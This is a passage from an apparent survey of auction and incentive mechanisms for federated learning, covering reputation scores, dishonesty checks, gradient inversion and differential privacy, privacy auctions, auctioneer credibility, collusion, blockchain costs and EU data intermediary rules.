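The buyer then hires the $k$ owners with the highest reputations. If both weights are one half, each task counts half as much as the one after it. An owner whose reputation has settled at 0.8 and who then contributes nothing falls to 0.4, but three honest tasks bring the score back to 0.75. An owner could therefore cheat every few tasks and keep a fairly high reputation. Fei and Rodríguez-Barroso (2025) make this strategy less attractive by reducing the reputation of owners whose performance is inconsistent. They then choose the owners who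 maximise reputation-weighted value within a budget.

For the contribution, Yang and colleagues use the Banzhaf index, which resembles the Shapley value but gives every group of other owners equal weight:

$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus i}\left[U(S \cup i) - U(S)\right]$$

In their model, however, the buyer's gain $U$ from a group is the sum of its gains from each member. Every difference in the formula is then the same, so the index reduces to the value of the owner's own improvement in accuracy minus the owner's pay. As printed, it gives full credit to two owners with identical data, which is the case such an index should handle.

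The experiments compare the buyer's gain under the reputation design with that from a randomised auction and a rule that puts price first. With 10 to 35 owners hired, the reputation design did 3% to 6% better on handwritten digits. On colour photographs, it did 8% to 13% better than the randomised auction and 22% to 25% better than the price-first rule. It is plausible that choosing on price alone reduces the buyer's gain more when the task is harder, but the reputation design also sets pay differently from the other two, so reputation may not account for the whole difference.

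Yang and colleagues also simulated three owners who send harmful updates, and all three ended up with lower reputations than the rest. They store the scores on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter afterwards. When attackers could tamper with the records, the buyer earned less than with the blockchain. But the blockchain only protects a score after someone has calculated it, so it would preserve a wrong score too.

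### Checking behaviour during training

Madabushi, Wasif and Cho (2025), in *MURIM*, look for signs of dishonesty in every round. MURIM sets rewards by formula, without bids, but an auctioneer could use its scores to rank bids. One check concerns computing power. The server expects a round to take

$$L^{\text{exp}} = \frac{\rho}{R^{\text{rep}}} + \Lambda,$$

where $\rho$ is the amount of computation, $R^{\text{rep}}$ is the power that the owner reported, and $\Lambda$ is a fixed delay. If the job needs 1,000 units, the owner reports 100 units per second and the delay is 2 seconds, the server expects an answer after 12 seconds. An owner who takes 22 seconds seems to have only half the power it reported. The server gives a score of 1 if the reported and inferred figures roughly agree, 0.5 if they differ a little more, and 0 otherwise.

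Another check measures each owner's contribution by how far its update points in the same direction as the combined update:

$$C = \lVert\Delta\rVert\,\cos\theta\,\lvert\cos\theta\rvert$$

Here $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the size of the update and $\theta$ the angle between the two. An update at 60 degrees counts for a quarter of its size, and one that points the opposite way counts as negative. The server scores owners whose contributions are far from everyone else's as untrustworthy, mainly to catch those who add the wrong amount of noise to protect their privacy. It multiplies the two scores to get the owner's reliability $P$ and builds up the evidence over the rounds. The reward for a round is

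$$I = a\,C + \frac{b}{L} + \frac{c\,P^{\zeta}}{1 + e^{-(P - r_0)/s}},$$

where $L$ is the time the owner took. The last term is a bonus that is small for owners with a reliability well below $r_0$ and rises steeply around that point.

Madabushi and colleagues simulated 100 owners, ten of them dishonest, and removed everyone whose reliability fell below a threshold. The table gives average results for several thresholds.

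| Data | Threshold | Dishonest owners who stayed | Honest owners removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, same mix for all | 0.10 to 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits, skewed | 0.07 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Digits, skewed | 0.10 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Income records, skewed | 0.10 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Income records, skewed | 0.15 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Income records, skewed | 0.30 | 0 | 10.0 |

The checks worked perfectly when all owners had similar data. With skewed data, the buyer had to accept a few dishonest owners or reject some honest ones, because an honest owner with unusual data looks much like a dishonest one. MURIM partly offsets this problem by giving unusual updates more weight when it merges the models, but only for owners who pass the check.

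The gains in accuracy are less convincing. With equally mixed income records, every threshold removed the same ten owners, yet accuracy varied between 67.7% and 74.9%, so a difference of a few points may be chance. Madabushi and colleagues also report up to 85% more robustness to harmful updates. They calculated this by comparing MURIM, which lost 0.87 percentage points, with a method that adds noise for privacy, which lost 5.92 points, but plain averaging lost only 1.29 points.

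These checks do not verify the claims that matter most in an auction. An owner with a fast computer and ordinary-looking updates can still overstate the size of its dataset. Madabushi and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee that honesty is the best strategy, or that the checks would work against owners who coordinate their lies.

### Sellers without a record

A reputation system also needs a starting value for newcomers. Suppose that owners are ranked by bid divided by reputation and that newcomers start at 0.5. To beat an established owner with a reputation of 0.9 who bids 6, a newcomer must bid below 3.33, even if its data is just as good. A higher starting value would help honest newcomers, but it would also help cheats. An owner whose reputation has dropped to 0.2 can register again under a new name and return to 0.5. Owners have nothing to gain from this only if the starting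 value is as low as the worst reputation in the market, and then newcomers hardly ever win. The problem is smaller for hospitals than for phones, because a hospital's identity is easy to confirm.

A low score can also be permanent. *Hire When You Need to* (2023) points out that owners who fall below the threshold never get the work that would rebuild their record, unless they have some way to redeem themselves. One bad measurement could therefore exclude an honest owner, and a score earned on one task may be a poor guide to another. A hospital with excellent scans of a rare disease could have a poor reputation because its earlier buyers wanted models of common ones. Tang and colleagues also criticize reputation-based selection for not considering data quality explicitly.

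*Hire When You Need to* proposes recruiting owners gradually during training instead of all at once, so that the buyer can learn about some before committing to others. Zeng and colleagues' rule of accepting each seller in the ranking with some probability would also let newcomers in occasionally. Either way, the buyer pays for some poor data to find out who has good data, and this costs more when each job is long or the buyer needs only one model.

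## Can the auction pay data owners for lost privacy?

The honest price described so far covers data, computation and communication. The owner also gives up some privacy, because a server can sometimes reconstruct the owner's records from the model update it receives.

### What an update can reveal

If a network's first layer connects every input to every neuron, an update contains a change for each of a first-layer neuron's weights, one per input, and for its bias, which is a constant. If the neuron responds to only one example in a batch, its weight changes are the example's values times some factor, and its bias change is the factor itself. For an example with the values 3 and 5 and a factor of 0.2, the weight changes are 0.6 and 1.0 and the bias change is 0.2. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives back 3 and 5.

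*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extends this to neurons that respond to several examples. The attack subtracts each recovered example from the update, which leaves some other neurons with a single example, and repeats. A server that only observed the training recovered 94% to 100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128. The attack needs this type of first layer and an update from a single batch, whereas the phones in McMahan and colleagues' work train on many batches before sending an update.

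Other attacks start from a guessed image and adjust it until it would produce the observed update. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) found that these attacks are unlikely to work on modern image models, even when the update comes from a single image. They didn't consider servers that tamper with the model or attackers who have a generative model of similar data. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), such generative models have improved reconstructions, and attacks now extend to text.

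The risk can stop a project even if nobody attacks. Valadi and colleagues describe two Swedish healthcare providers who used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority concluded that the model weights might expose sensitive information, and the project went no further.

### Noise and the privacy budget

Owners can limit the risk by adding random noise to what they send. The standard measure of the remaining risk is the privacy budget, $\epsilon$. An algorithm $A$ is $\epsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record and any set of outputs $S$,

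$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S].$$

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain condition. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so the hospital can meet this definition by adding Laplace noise, a random number centred on zero with an average size of $1/\epsilon$. The last column of the table shows how sure an adversary could become that a patient has the condition, if the adversary starts out 50% sure and knows everyone else's record.

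| $\epsilon$ | Average error in the count | $e^{\epsilon}$ | Adversary's highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.11 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 148 | 99% |

Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) note that there is no standard method for choosing $\epsilon$. In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, they suggest choosing it by first deciding what odds to allow an adversary. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) states that the differential privacy guarantee loses its meaning when $\epsilon$ is large, and that it is unclear whether any value above zero can be clearly interpreted.

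In federated learning, the owner caps the size of its update to limit how much any record can change it, and then adds noise to every number in the update. The buyer has a reason to pay for a larger $\epsilon$ because it means less noise and a more useful update.

### Privacy as something to buy

Ghosh and Roth (2010), in *Selling Privacy at Auction*, were the first to treat $\epsilon$ as a good that a buyer could procure by reverse auction. In the simplest version of their model, a person's cost is

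$$c = v\,\epsilon,$$

where $v$ is the person's privacy valuation, which only they know. If two people have valuations of 2 and 6, using their data at $\epsilon = 0.5$ costs them 1 and 3.

The formula follows from the definition of $\epsilon$. Taking part can change the probability of any future event, such as an insurer's refusal, by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$, so it can change the person's expected wellbeing by at most $e^{\epsilon} - 1$ times its original value. This multiplier is close to $\epsilon$ when $\epsilon$ is small (0.105 at $\epsilon = 0.1$) but much larger when $\epsilon$ is large (147 at $\epsilon = 5$), so the formula can then greatly understate the risk. Ghosh and Roth consider only values of $\epsilon$ below 1.

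In Ghosh and Roth's model, a buyer wants to know how many of $n$ people have a condition. A hospital already holds the answers, so people can lie about how much they value their privacy but not about their health. Ghosh and Roth prove that an accurate estimate requires buying at least a certain privacy loss $\epsilon$ from nearly everyone, and that buying the same amount from each of them is close to optimal. This reduces the problem to an ordinary reverse auction for identical units.

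For a buyer with a fixed budget $B$, their auction sorts the valuations from lowest to highest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$\frac{v_k}{n-k} \le \frac{B}{k}.$$

The auction uses the data of the first $k$ people at $\epsilon = 1/(n-k)$ and pays each of them $B/k$ or $v_{k+1}/(n-k)$, whichever is lower. This is Singer's budget rule, except that each seller's cost depends on how many others sell.

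For example, suppose 1,000 people have valuations of 1, 2, 3, up to 1,000, and the budget is 8,100. The auction buys $\epsilon = 0.01$ from 900 people and pays them 9 each. The buyer counts the cases among them, adds 50 as a guess for the 100 people left out, and adds noise with an average size of 100. The estimate is within about 160 of the true number at least two times in three. To halve this error, the buyer would need 950 people at $\epsilon = 0.02$ and a budget of 18,050.

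### When the bid reveals the data

This auction compensates people for the use of their health records but not for what their bids reveal. Ghosh and Roth give the example of Alice, who visits a cancer specialist and then asks for much more money for her privacy. Anyone who sees her new bid can guess why she raised it.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a condition. The healthy patients' valuations are evenly spread between 0 and 20, and the sick patients' between 0 and 100. An honest bid of 60 proves that the patient is sick, and an honest bid of 15 lowers the chance that the patient is sick from 20% to about 5%. The auctioneer learns this even about patients who lose and receive nothing.

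Ghosh and Roth prove that no auction can solve this problem in general. If valuations can be arbitrarily high and the auction must protect the bids as well as the data, it can't estimate the count any better than someone who always guesses $n/2$. Any better estimate requires buying a total $\epsilon$ of at least 0.29, however high the valuations are, so the buyer must pay at least 0.29 times the lowest valuation. But the total payment must not reveal the bids either, and under differential privacy, a payment that is impossible for one set of bids must be impossible for all of them. For any finite sum, some set of bids is high enough to rule it out, so no finite payment is possible. The auction could refuse bids above some limit, but then the people who care most about privacy would stay away, and the estimate would be biased.

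*Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data* (Fleischer and Lyu, 2012) avoids the impossibility result by offering everyone the same contract instead of asking for bids. The contract lists a payment for each type of data, and people can only accept or refuse. The payments are set so that the same share of each type accepts, which means accepting reveals nothing about a person's type. In the example, 80% of healthy patients have valuations of up to 16, and 80% of sick patients have valuations of up to 80. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the contract therefore promises 1.60 to a healthy patient and 8 to a sick one. The buyer then looks up the data of those who accepted, pays them, and estimates the count to within 33 with probability at least two-thirds.

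The solution is only partial because the buyer must know how valuations are distributed within each type. If sick patients were more reluctant than expected, a refusal would again suggest illness. The buyer also has to verify each person's type, which is easy with a hospital database but not in federated learning, where only the owner sees the records.

The payments also need noise, since a payment of exactly 8 would identify a sick patient. In the example, the noise has an average size of 64, so almost half the patients who accept would owe the buyer money. They gain only on average, and few people would sign such a contract.

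### FL-Market: noisy updates for sale

*FL-Market* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2021) brings this idea to federated learning. In each round of training, the buyer announces a budget, and data owners submit bids containing a valuation function, the largest $\epsilon$ they will tolerate, and a data size. The auctioneer, called the broker, decides how much $\epsilon$ to buy from each owner and what to pay. The owners add the corresponding noise to their updates before sending them, so they don't have to trust the broker with their raw updates.

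The usual weighted average suits these updates poorly because it gives an owner with a lot of data a large weight even if its update is mostly noise. Zheng and colleagues instead choose the weights $\lambda_i$ that minimise a limit on the error,

$$\sum_i \lambda_i^2\,\sigma_i + \Bigl(L\sum_i |\lambda_i - W_i|\Bigr)^2,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the variance of owner $i$'s noise, $W_i$ its share of the data and $L$ the cap on the size of an update. The first term measures the noise, and the second the distortion from departing from the data shares. Suppose two owners have equal amounts of data, $L$ is 1 and the noise variances are 1 and 5. Equal weights give 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.5. The best weights are 0.7 and 0.3, which give 0.49 + 0.45 + 0.16 = 1.1.

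The best weights depend on how much $\epsilon$ the auction buys and have no simple formula, so the auction is hard to design by hand. Zheng and colleagues therefore train two neural networks on 102,400 simulated sets of bids. One chooses each owner's $\epsilon$ from nine levels between zero and the owner's maximum, and the other divides the budget into payments. Training minimises the error limit plus two penalties. The first is for regret, which is the most an owner could gain by lying, as a share of its privacy cost. The second applies when honest owners lose money.

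The experiments run for 100 rounds, and in each round ten owners drawn from a pool of 1,000 submit bids. The buyer wants a simple model that classifies records of computer network traffic into five types. The table compares the auction with RegretNet, an earlier learned auction that buys either all of an owner's $\epsilon$ or none, at random. Both columns show averages for the case where all owners have the same mix of data.

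| Auction | Regret | Loss to honest owners, as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 93.5% | 16.8% |
| RegretNet with several levels of $\epsilon$ | 77.2% | 15.1% |
| FL-Market's auction and weights | 5.6% | 2.7% |

FL-Market's auction also produced more accurate models, partly because RegretNet sometimes bought nothing in a round. With skewed data, its regret was 4.3%.

These auctions are only approximately truthful. In the learned auction of Jiao and colleagues, the network selects the winners and a separate step calculates their critical payments. Here the network sets the payments directly, and the penalty only discourages rules that reward lying. The regret figures come from a computer search for gains from lying, so the largest possible gains may be higher. A few owners may also be able to gain much more than the 5.6% average, and a network trained on one range of bids may do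 worse on others.

Zheng and colleagues also offer a simpler rule for owners who sell either all of their $\epsilon$ or none, and they say it is exactly truthful. It ranks owners by price per unit of data and $\epsilon$ and divides the whole budget among the winners. But the rule leaves out Singer's comparison with the next bid, so an owner who would lose with an honest bid can sometimes win at a profit by bidding below its cost.

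### MFG-RegretNet: a learned auction for crowds

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy as Commodity*, propose a learned auction for larger markets. It has six steps:

1. The buyer publishes a training task.
2. Data owners register and state their privacy requirements.
3. Each owner bids a privacy valuation, a maximum $\epsilon$, the size of its model and the model's accuracy on its own data.
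4. A broker runs the auction, and the buyer pays the winners.
5. The winners train the model and add noise according to the $\epsilon$ they sold.
6. The buyer's server averages the updates, with weights proportional to $\epsilon$.

Predicting how owners will bid normally requires considering every owner's response to every other. Sun and colleagues simplify this with a mean-field game, in which each owner responds only to the overall distribution of bids. In a market of 100 owners, one owner who raises its bid by 1 raises the average by only 0.01. They prove that the error from this simplification shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of owners, so quadrupling the owners halves it. The proof covers the exact solution of the mean-field game, but the neural network that runs the auction learns to approximate that solution from the individual bids and their average.

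They tested the auction with 100 owners on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's colour photographs. The table shows the total payment per round, out of a budget of 50, and the final accuracy after 200 rounds. PAC is a version of Ghosh and Roth's budget auction, and CSRA is an earlier reverse auction for private federated learning.

| Method | Payment per round | Digits, mild skew | Digits, severe skew | Photographs |
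|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | 8.2 | 92.6% | 84.9% | 36.8% |
| CSRA | 31.8 | 90.1% | 80.2% | 27.4% |
| RegretNet | 49.2 | 92.8% | 86.3% | 36.6% |
| FL-Market's auction | 49.4 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 35.4% |
| MFG-RegretNet | 50.0 | 92.4% | 84.8% | 36.0% |
| Training without noise | – | 92.6% | 85.7% | 36.7% |

Sun and colleagues call the total payment "revenue" and count a high figure as a success. They also measure welfare only by the owners' gains, which rise with the payments. A buyer would prefer to pay less, and PAC reached the same accuracy for about a sixth of the money. The extra payment didn't buy less noise either, since Sun and colleagues report almost the same average $\epsilon$ under every method. Most of the models did about as well as the one without noise, so the experiments can't show whether buying more $\epsilon$ improves a model.

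The learned auction's speed is also only a small advantage. With 500 owners, it was about 100 times faster than the other auctions, but those took only about 0.15 seconds, which is little compared with a round of training. PAC mainly has to sort 500 numbers, so a better program for it would probably be much faster.

MFG-RegretNet had the lowest average regret of the learned auctions, while PAC and VCG had almost none. MFG-RegretNet's payment rule multiplies each owner's bid by a learned fraction, so an owner who bids more receives more unless the network lowers the fraction. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the regret penalty to prevent it. Because the fraction is always below 1, an owner who bids honestly is paid less than the bid and makes a loss, unless the auction takes less $\epsilon$ than the bid covers. Sun and colleagues say that the fraction ensures that nobody loses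 money, but this is true for buyers in an ordinary auction, not for sellers.

The privacy loss $\epsilon$ is between 0.1 and 5 in each round, and the losses add up. Sun and colleagues estimate a total of between 2 and 100 over 200 rounds, and at 100 the privacy guarantee is meaningless. Their auction prices each round without accounting for the privacy lost in other rounds.

### Does stating epsilon in a bid reveal anything?

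Sun and colleagues argue that owners can safely disclose their $\epsilon$ in a bid because honesty is the best strategy, so the disclosure leaks no more than taking part in the auction already does.

Honest bidding makes the problem worse, however, because Alice's bid then reveals what her privacy is worth to her. Her maximum $\epsilon$ can be revealing too, since stating a small one suggests illness if sick patients tend to insist on small values. The noise doesn't hide this information, because owners add it to their updates and not to their bids.

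Their own formula for the valuation ties it to the data:

$$v = \alpha\,\frac{u}{\epsilon} + \beta\,|\mathcal{D}| + \gamma\,\Delta$$

Here $u$ is the accuracy of the owner's local model, $|\mathcal{D}|$ the number of records, $\Delta$ the distance of the owner's data mix from the population's, and the Greek letters are constants. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 2$, and an owner with 500 records bids a valuation of 2.1, an accuracy of 0.8 and an $\epsilon$ of 2. The first two terms are 0.4 and 0.5, so the auctioneer can work out that $\Delta$ is 0.6. A clinic that made this bid would disclose that its patients are very unusual. The simulations don't test this, because they set $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to zero or draw the valuations at random.

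Sun and colleagues partly concede the point by making an exception for whatever participation reveals, and they assume a broker who keeps the bids secret. Zheng and colleagues assume that the bids used to train their network are not private. Hiding the bids from the auctioneer would help, but in MFG-RegretNet the server also needs the $\epsilon$ purchased from each owner to weight that owner's update, and that amount depends on the bid.

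## Who runs the auction, and why must they be trusted?

Truthful payment rules give sellers a reason to bid their costs, but only if the auctioneer applies the rules honestly. In Cheng and colleagues' market, the auctioneer has five tasks:

1. It collects the sealed bundles from districts and drone operators, and the minimum data sizes and valuations from buyers.
2. It rules out every trade in which the dataset is too small for the buyer.
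3. It chooses the assignment, by exact search or by the greedy rule.
4. It calculates each winner's payment.
5. It announces the result, and the buyers pay the sellers through a bank where they all have accounts.

In some designs, a base station or a roadside unit (a fixed radio that serves passing vehicles) runs the auction. Bidders have to trust it because only the auctioneer sees all the bids. They can't check that a winner's payment, which depends on the other bids, is correct, or that a losing bid was beaten by a better one. Other designs have no third party. In FMore, the scoring auction of Zeng and colleagues, the buyer's own server collects the bids and picks the winners.

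### Inventing a losing bid

Suppose a buyer runs a second-price reverse auction and two data owners bid 6 and 9. The lower bidder should receive 9, but the buyer could claim that the next bid was 6.5 and pay that instead. The winner sees only its own bid and its payment, so it cannot tell that the buyer lied.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call a deviation by the auctioneer safe if every bidder's observations have an innocent explanation. An auction is credible if the auctioneer can't gain from any safe deviation. They quote a Connecticut auctioneer who charged an elderly customer the full amount of his mailed bids, even when the second-highest bid was considerably lower.

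A third-party auctioneer could cheat for its own profit by telling the buyer that the price is 9, telling the owner that it is 6.5, and keeping the difference. Cheng and colleagues' bank makes this harder because the buyer's money goes straight to the seller, so both see the same amount. The bank doesn't stop an auctioneer from favouring the buyer by misreporting a competing bid. In the earlier example, an owner and a drone operator bid 10 together and receive 14 because the competing pair asks for 14. If the auctioneer claimed that the competing pair had asked for 10.50, the buyer would save 3.50.

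Sellers who expect this treatment will bid above their costs.

### Three properties, of which an auction can have two

If winners receive their own bids, inventing a bid achieves nothing, because an owner who bid 9 and receives 8 knows it has been underpaid. But owners then bid above their costs, as in the earlier example, where costs are spread evenly up to 12 and an owner with a cost of 6 bids 9 against one rival. The buyer pays no more on average, because an honest second-price auction would pay this owner the losing rival's cost, which also averages 9. However, each owner now has to estimate its rivals' costs.

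First-price auctions are also vulnerable to leaked bids. If an owner whose cost is 6 has made the lowest bid so far, 9, the auctioneer could tell a friend whose cost is 8. The friend could then bid 8.99 and take the job. In a second-price auction, the owner would have bid 6, and the tip would be useless because the friend could win only by accepting 6 or less, which is below the friend's cost.

Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction that maximizes the auctioneer's expected gain can have any two of the properties in this table, but not all three. They assume that only winners pay or receive money and that all bidders' private values are drawn independently from the same distribution.

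| Reverse auction | One sealed bid per seller | Truthful | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Descending price | No | Yes | Yes |

In the descending auction, the buyer announces a falling price, and sellers leave when it no longer covers their costs. Suppose there are two sellers, and the buyer values the job at 20 but starts at 10, the highest price it is willing to pay. The seller with a cost of 9 leaves at 9, and the other seller wins at that price.

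The buyer could pretend that the rival is still there and keep lowering the price, but it would gain less on average. It knows only that the remaining owner's cost is below 9. If it stops at 9, it gains 11 for certain. If it continues to 8, it gains 12 with a probability of 8/9 and otherwise has nobody left to hire, for an average gain of about 10.7. The buyer therefore does best by following the rules, even if it speaks to each owner privately.

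This takes many messages, which a hospital can manage more easily than a phone that is online for an hour a night. It may not suit complicated markets either. A supplement to *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) extends the analysis to auctions of several items with matroid constraints, under which a greedy choice always finds the best set. An example is a buyer who can hire any three owners. Matching buyers, districts and drones doesn't fit those constraints.

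The first-price auction also loses its credibility if the buyer's maximum price is private, as Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) show for ordinary auctions in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*. In a reverse auction, the buyer could get a bid of 9 from one owner and then tell the next owner that it will pay at most 8. If the second owner accepts, the buyer saves 1, and if not, it still has the bid of 9. Owners who expect this raise their bids from the start, so the buyer ends up worse off. Announcing the maximum price publicly solves the problem, but sending it to each phone separately doesn't, because no owner can see what the others received.

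### Replacing the trusted party

Sun and colleagues suggest that secure multi-party computation or trusted hardware could replace their trusted broker, but they build neither. Other researchers have built parts of a market with smart contracts. These techniques provide different kinds of proof.

In secure multi-party computation, each owner splits its bid into random pieces and sends one piece to each of several servers. With two servers, a bid of 6 might become 41 and −35. Neither server can work out the bid from its piece, but by exchanging messages they can add and compare bids to find the winner and the payment. The bids stay secret unless the servers pool their pieces. Some versions also prove that every server followed the procedure. A buyer and an association of data owners could each run one server, since they have little reason to help each other cheat.

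Trusted hardware is a processor with a sealed-off area that even the machine's operator can't see inside. The processor runs the auction there and signs a statement identifying the program, and owners can check this statement before they bid. This proves that the published program processed the bids it received, but the operator could withhold some bids, and everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

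A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that many computers run and check. It proves that the announced rule produced the result from the recorded bids, but it also makes the bids public. Srivastava, Jain and colleagues (2025) use one in *D2M* to run a forward auction, in which buyers compete for data. The highest bid wins, and the contract holds the buyer's money until training ends. They acknowledge that they have no defence yet against fake bids, colluding buyers, or people who see a pending bid and submit their own ahead of it.

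They plan to consider commit-reveal schemes, in which bidders first publish a scrambled version of their bids and reveal the bids after the deadline. This hides the bids until the deadline, but it doesn't fully protect a second-price auction. Suppose the buyer registers five fake sellers and commits to bids of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. After the real owners reveal 6 and 9, the buyer reveals only its bids of 7 and above, and pays 7 instead of 9. If the buyer loses a deposit for each unrevealed bid, this trick costs two deposits and saves 2, so any deposit above 1 makes it unprofitable.

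No technique stops a buyer from entering a fake bid before it knows the real ones, but such a bid works just like a secret maximum price. For example, a fake bid of 6.5 saves the buyer money if a real owner bids less, and otherwise the buyer hires nobody.

### What a smart contract costs to run

Blockchains measure computation in units called gas, whose price varies between networks. In 2026, two teams published detailed costs for federated learning, although neither team's system runs an auction.

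In *AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026), data owners pay a deposit to reserve a place in each training round, train, and record a fingerprint of their update on the blockchain. The models are stored off the blockchain. With 200 owners and 12 rounds, the contract used 829.7 million gas, or about 350,000 per owner per round. Reserving places and recording fingerprints used about 87% of the total. The model was exactly as accurate as one trained with ordinary federated learning.

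The marketplace in *A Lifecycle Cost Analysis of Smart-Contract-Coordinated Federated Learning Marketplaces* (Mantegazine, Leidemer and Geyer, 2026) matches buyers and data owners by offer and acceptance. A training job used about 3.8 million gas for each owner hired, mostly for registration and setting up the contract. Each recorded update then added only about 147,000 gas. With three owners, setup used as much gas as the first 20 rounds of training.

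Both systems therefore need around 4 million gas per owner for a short job. If a million units cost $3, that would be about $12, which is negligible for a hospital but probably more than a phone owner would earn. Networks built on top of Ethereum charge much less per unit of gas. Both teams measured gas on simulated local blockchains, so their results don't include the delays of a public network.

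An auction would add at least two transactions per owner for committing and revealing bids, plus the computation needed to choose the winners. A contract wouldn't have to solve the assignment problem if it could check someone else's solution. In a market with only buyers and data owners, checking is easy because the profits in a core outcome prove that an assignment is the best one. In the running example, someone could submit the best assignment with profits of 9 for A, 7 for B, 1 for X and 0 for Y. The contract would check that these add up to the assignment's surplus of 17 and that no buyer and owner could create more together than their combined profits. That takes one sum and three comparisons. With drones, the core may be empty, and then no such proof exists.

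### Trusting someone with bids and with updates

Different parties can handle the bids and the model updates. In Cheng and colleagues' market, the base station receives the bids and the drones receive the updates. Sun and colleagues' broker receives only bids, while in FMore the same server receives both. An auctioneer might underpay a data owner or leak what the owner's bid reveals, whereas an aggregator might reconstruct the owner's records from its updates.

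Secure aggregation can hide each owner's update from the server. Suppose two owners have updates of 3 and 5 and agree on a random number, 7. One sends 3 + 7 = 10 and the other sends 5 − 7 = −2. The server adds them to get the correct total, 8, without receiving either original update. Other methods encrypt the updates or add noise to them, which can be slow. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026), a study of models for heart disease risk, plain averaging finished about seven hours sooner than the protected versions for a neural network but was no faster for a simpler model.

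Hiding individual updates also prevents the buyer from checking them, so methods that measure each owner's contribution no longer work. Balla and Lalis instead have the coordinator test every update separately and let auditors download the updates and repeat the work. This leaves evidence if the coordinator merged the models incorrectly or left someone out, but it doesn't prove that the merge was correct and complete. Any auditor could also try to reconstruct an owner's data from the updates.

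In Srivastava and colleagues' system, randomly chosen groups of computers repeat the merging, and each group grows until enough of its computers agree. Accuracy fell by less than 3% when up to 30% of the computers were dishonest. But every computer in a group receives the owners' updates, so this protection against errors also exposes the updates to more people.

### Colluding sellers

Even an honest auctioneer can't stop sellers from agreeing on their bids in advance. Sun and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues all leave such collusion out of their analyses.

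In a second-price auction, a deal between owners to limit bidding is easy to keep. Suppose three owners have costs of 6, 9 and 12, and the owner with a cost of 9 agrees to stay out. The first owner then receives 12 instead of 9 and can share the extra 3. If the second owner broke the deal, it could win only by bidding below 6, and would then receive 6 for work that costs it 9.

A first-price auction gives the second owner a reason to break the same agreement. To benefit from it, the first owner would have to bid just under 12, say 11.90. The second owner could then bid 11.80, win the job, and earn 2.80, which is more than an equal share of the extra 3. A buyer who worries about collusion therefore has another reason to pay winners what they bid.

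Publishing results can make collusion easier. Akbarpour and Li mention that keeping the winner's identity secret gives members of a cartel an incentive to cheat each other. A blockchain that records every bid lets sellers check that the auctioneer followed the rules, but a cartel can use the same record to see whether its members bid as agreed.

### One seller with several names

Zeng and colleagues also exclude false names from their analysis. In the earlier example of Singer's budget rule, the owners who bid 2, 3 and 4 share a budget of 12 equally. If the owner who bid 2 registers again under a false name and offers a copy of its data for another 2, the three lowest bids become 2, 2 and 3, and the payment for each is still 4. That owner then receives 8 for one dataset, the honest owner who bid 4 loses its place, and the buyer pays 12 for two datasets instead of three.

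Deposits don't prevent this. Balla and Lalis return the deposit for any update in the right format, including a copied one. Limits on each account don't affect someone with many accounts. They acknowledge that their system can't guarantee fair rewards when people use false identities.

The suggested payment rule, which can share a reward pool in proportion to the square of each owner's score, discourages splitting one dataset in two. If two owners each have a score of 2, each receives half the pool. If one of them splits its data into two updates that each score 1, its combined share falls to a third. But if it submits two copies that each score 2, its share rises to two thirds. Checking identities is a more reliable protection. For phones, a mobile operator could perhaps link each bid to a subscription, which is an advantage of using base stations as auctioneers.

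### Rules for data intermediaries

The European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022 requires neutrality from services that set up commercial relationships between data holders and businesses that want to use their data. The Act might well cover a company that runs auctions for many buyers, although the case is less clear in federated learning because the raw data never moves. It would not cover a buyer who runs an auction only for its own purchases.

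Intermediaries must notify the authorities, must not use the data for their own purposes, and must provide the service through a separate legal entity. A mobile operator would therefore need a separate company to run Cheng and colleagues' auction. The analytics company SealMetrics reports in *Data Intermediation Services* that only 27 businesses have signed up, when 100 to 150 were expected.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would loosen these rules. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, registration would become voluntary, and only registered providers could use an official EU label. SealMetrics says the proposal would also remove the requirement for a separate legal entity. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that it would weaken the safeguards that make intermediaries trustworthy.

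The proposal was not yet law in late October 2026. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), and White reported the next day that they still had to negotiate with the Parliament (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The 2022 rules apply until those negotiations succeed.

A draft that the member states discussed in April would explicitly require access and prices to be fair, transparent and non-discriminatory, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). That would presumably forbid an invented bid of 6.5, but an owner who sees only its own payment still could not tell that the auctioneer had invented one.

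## How do these auctions fare over many rounds and in practice?

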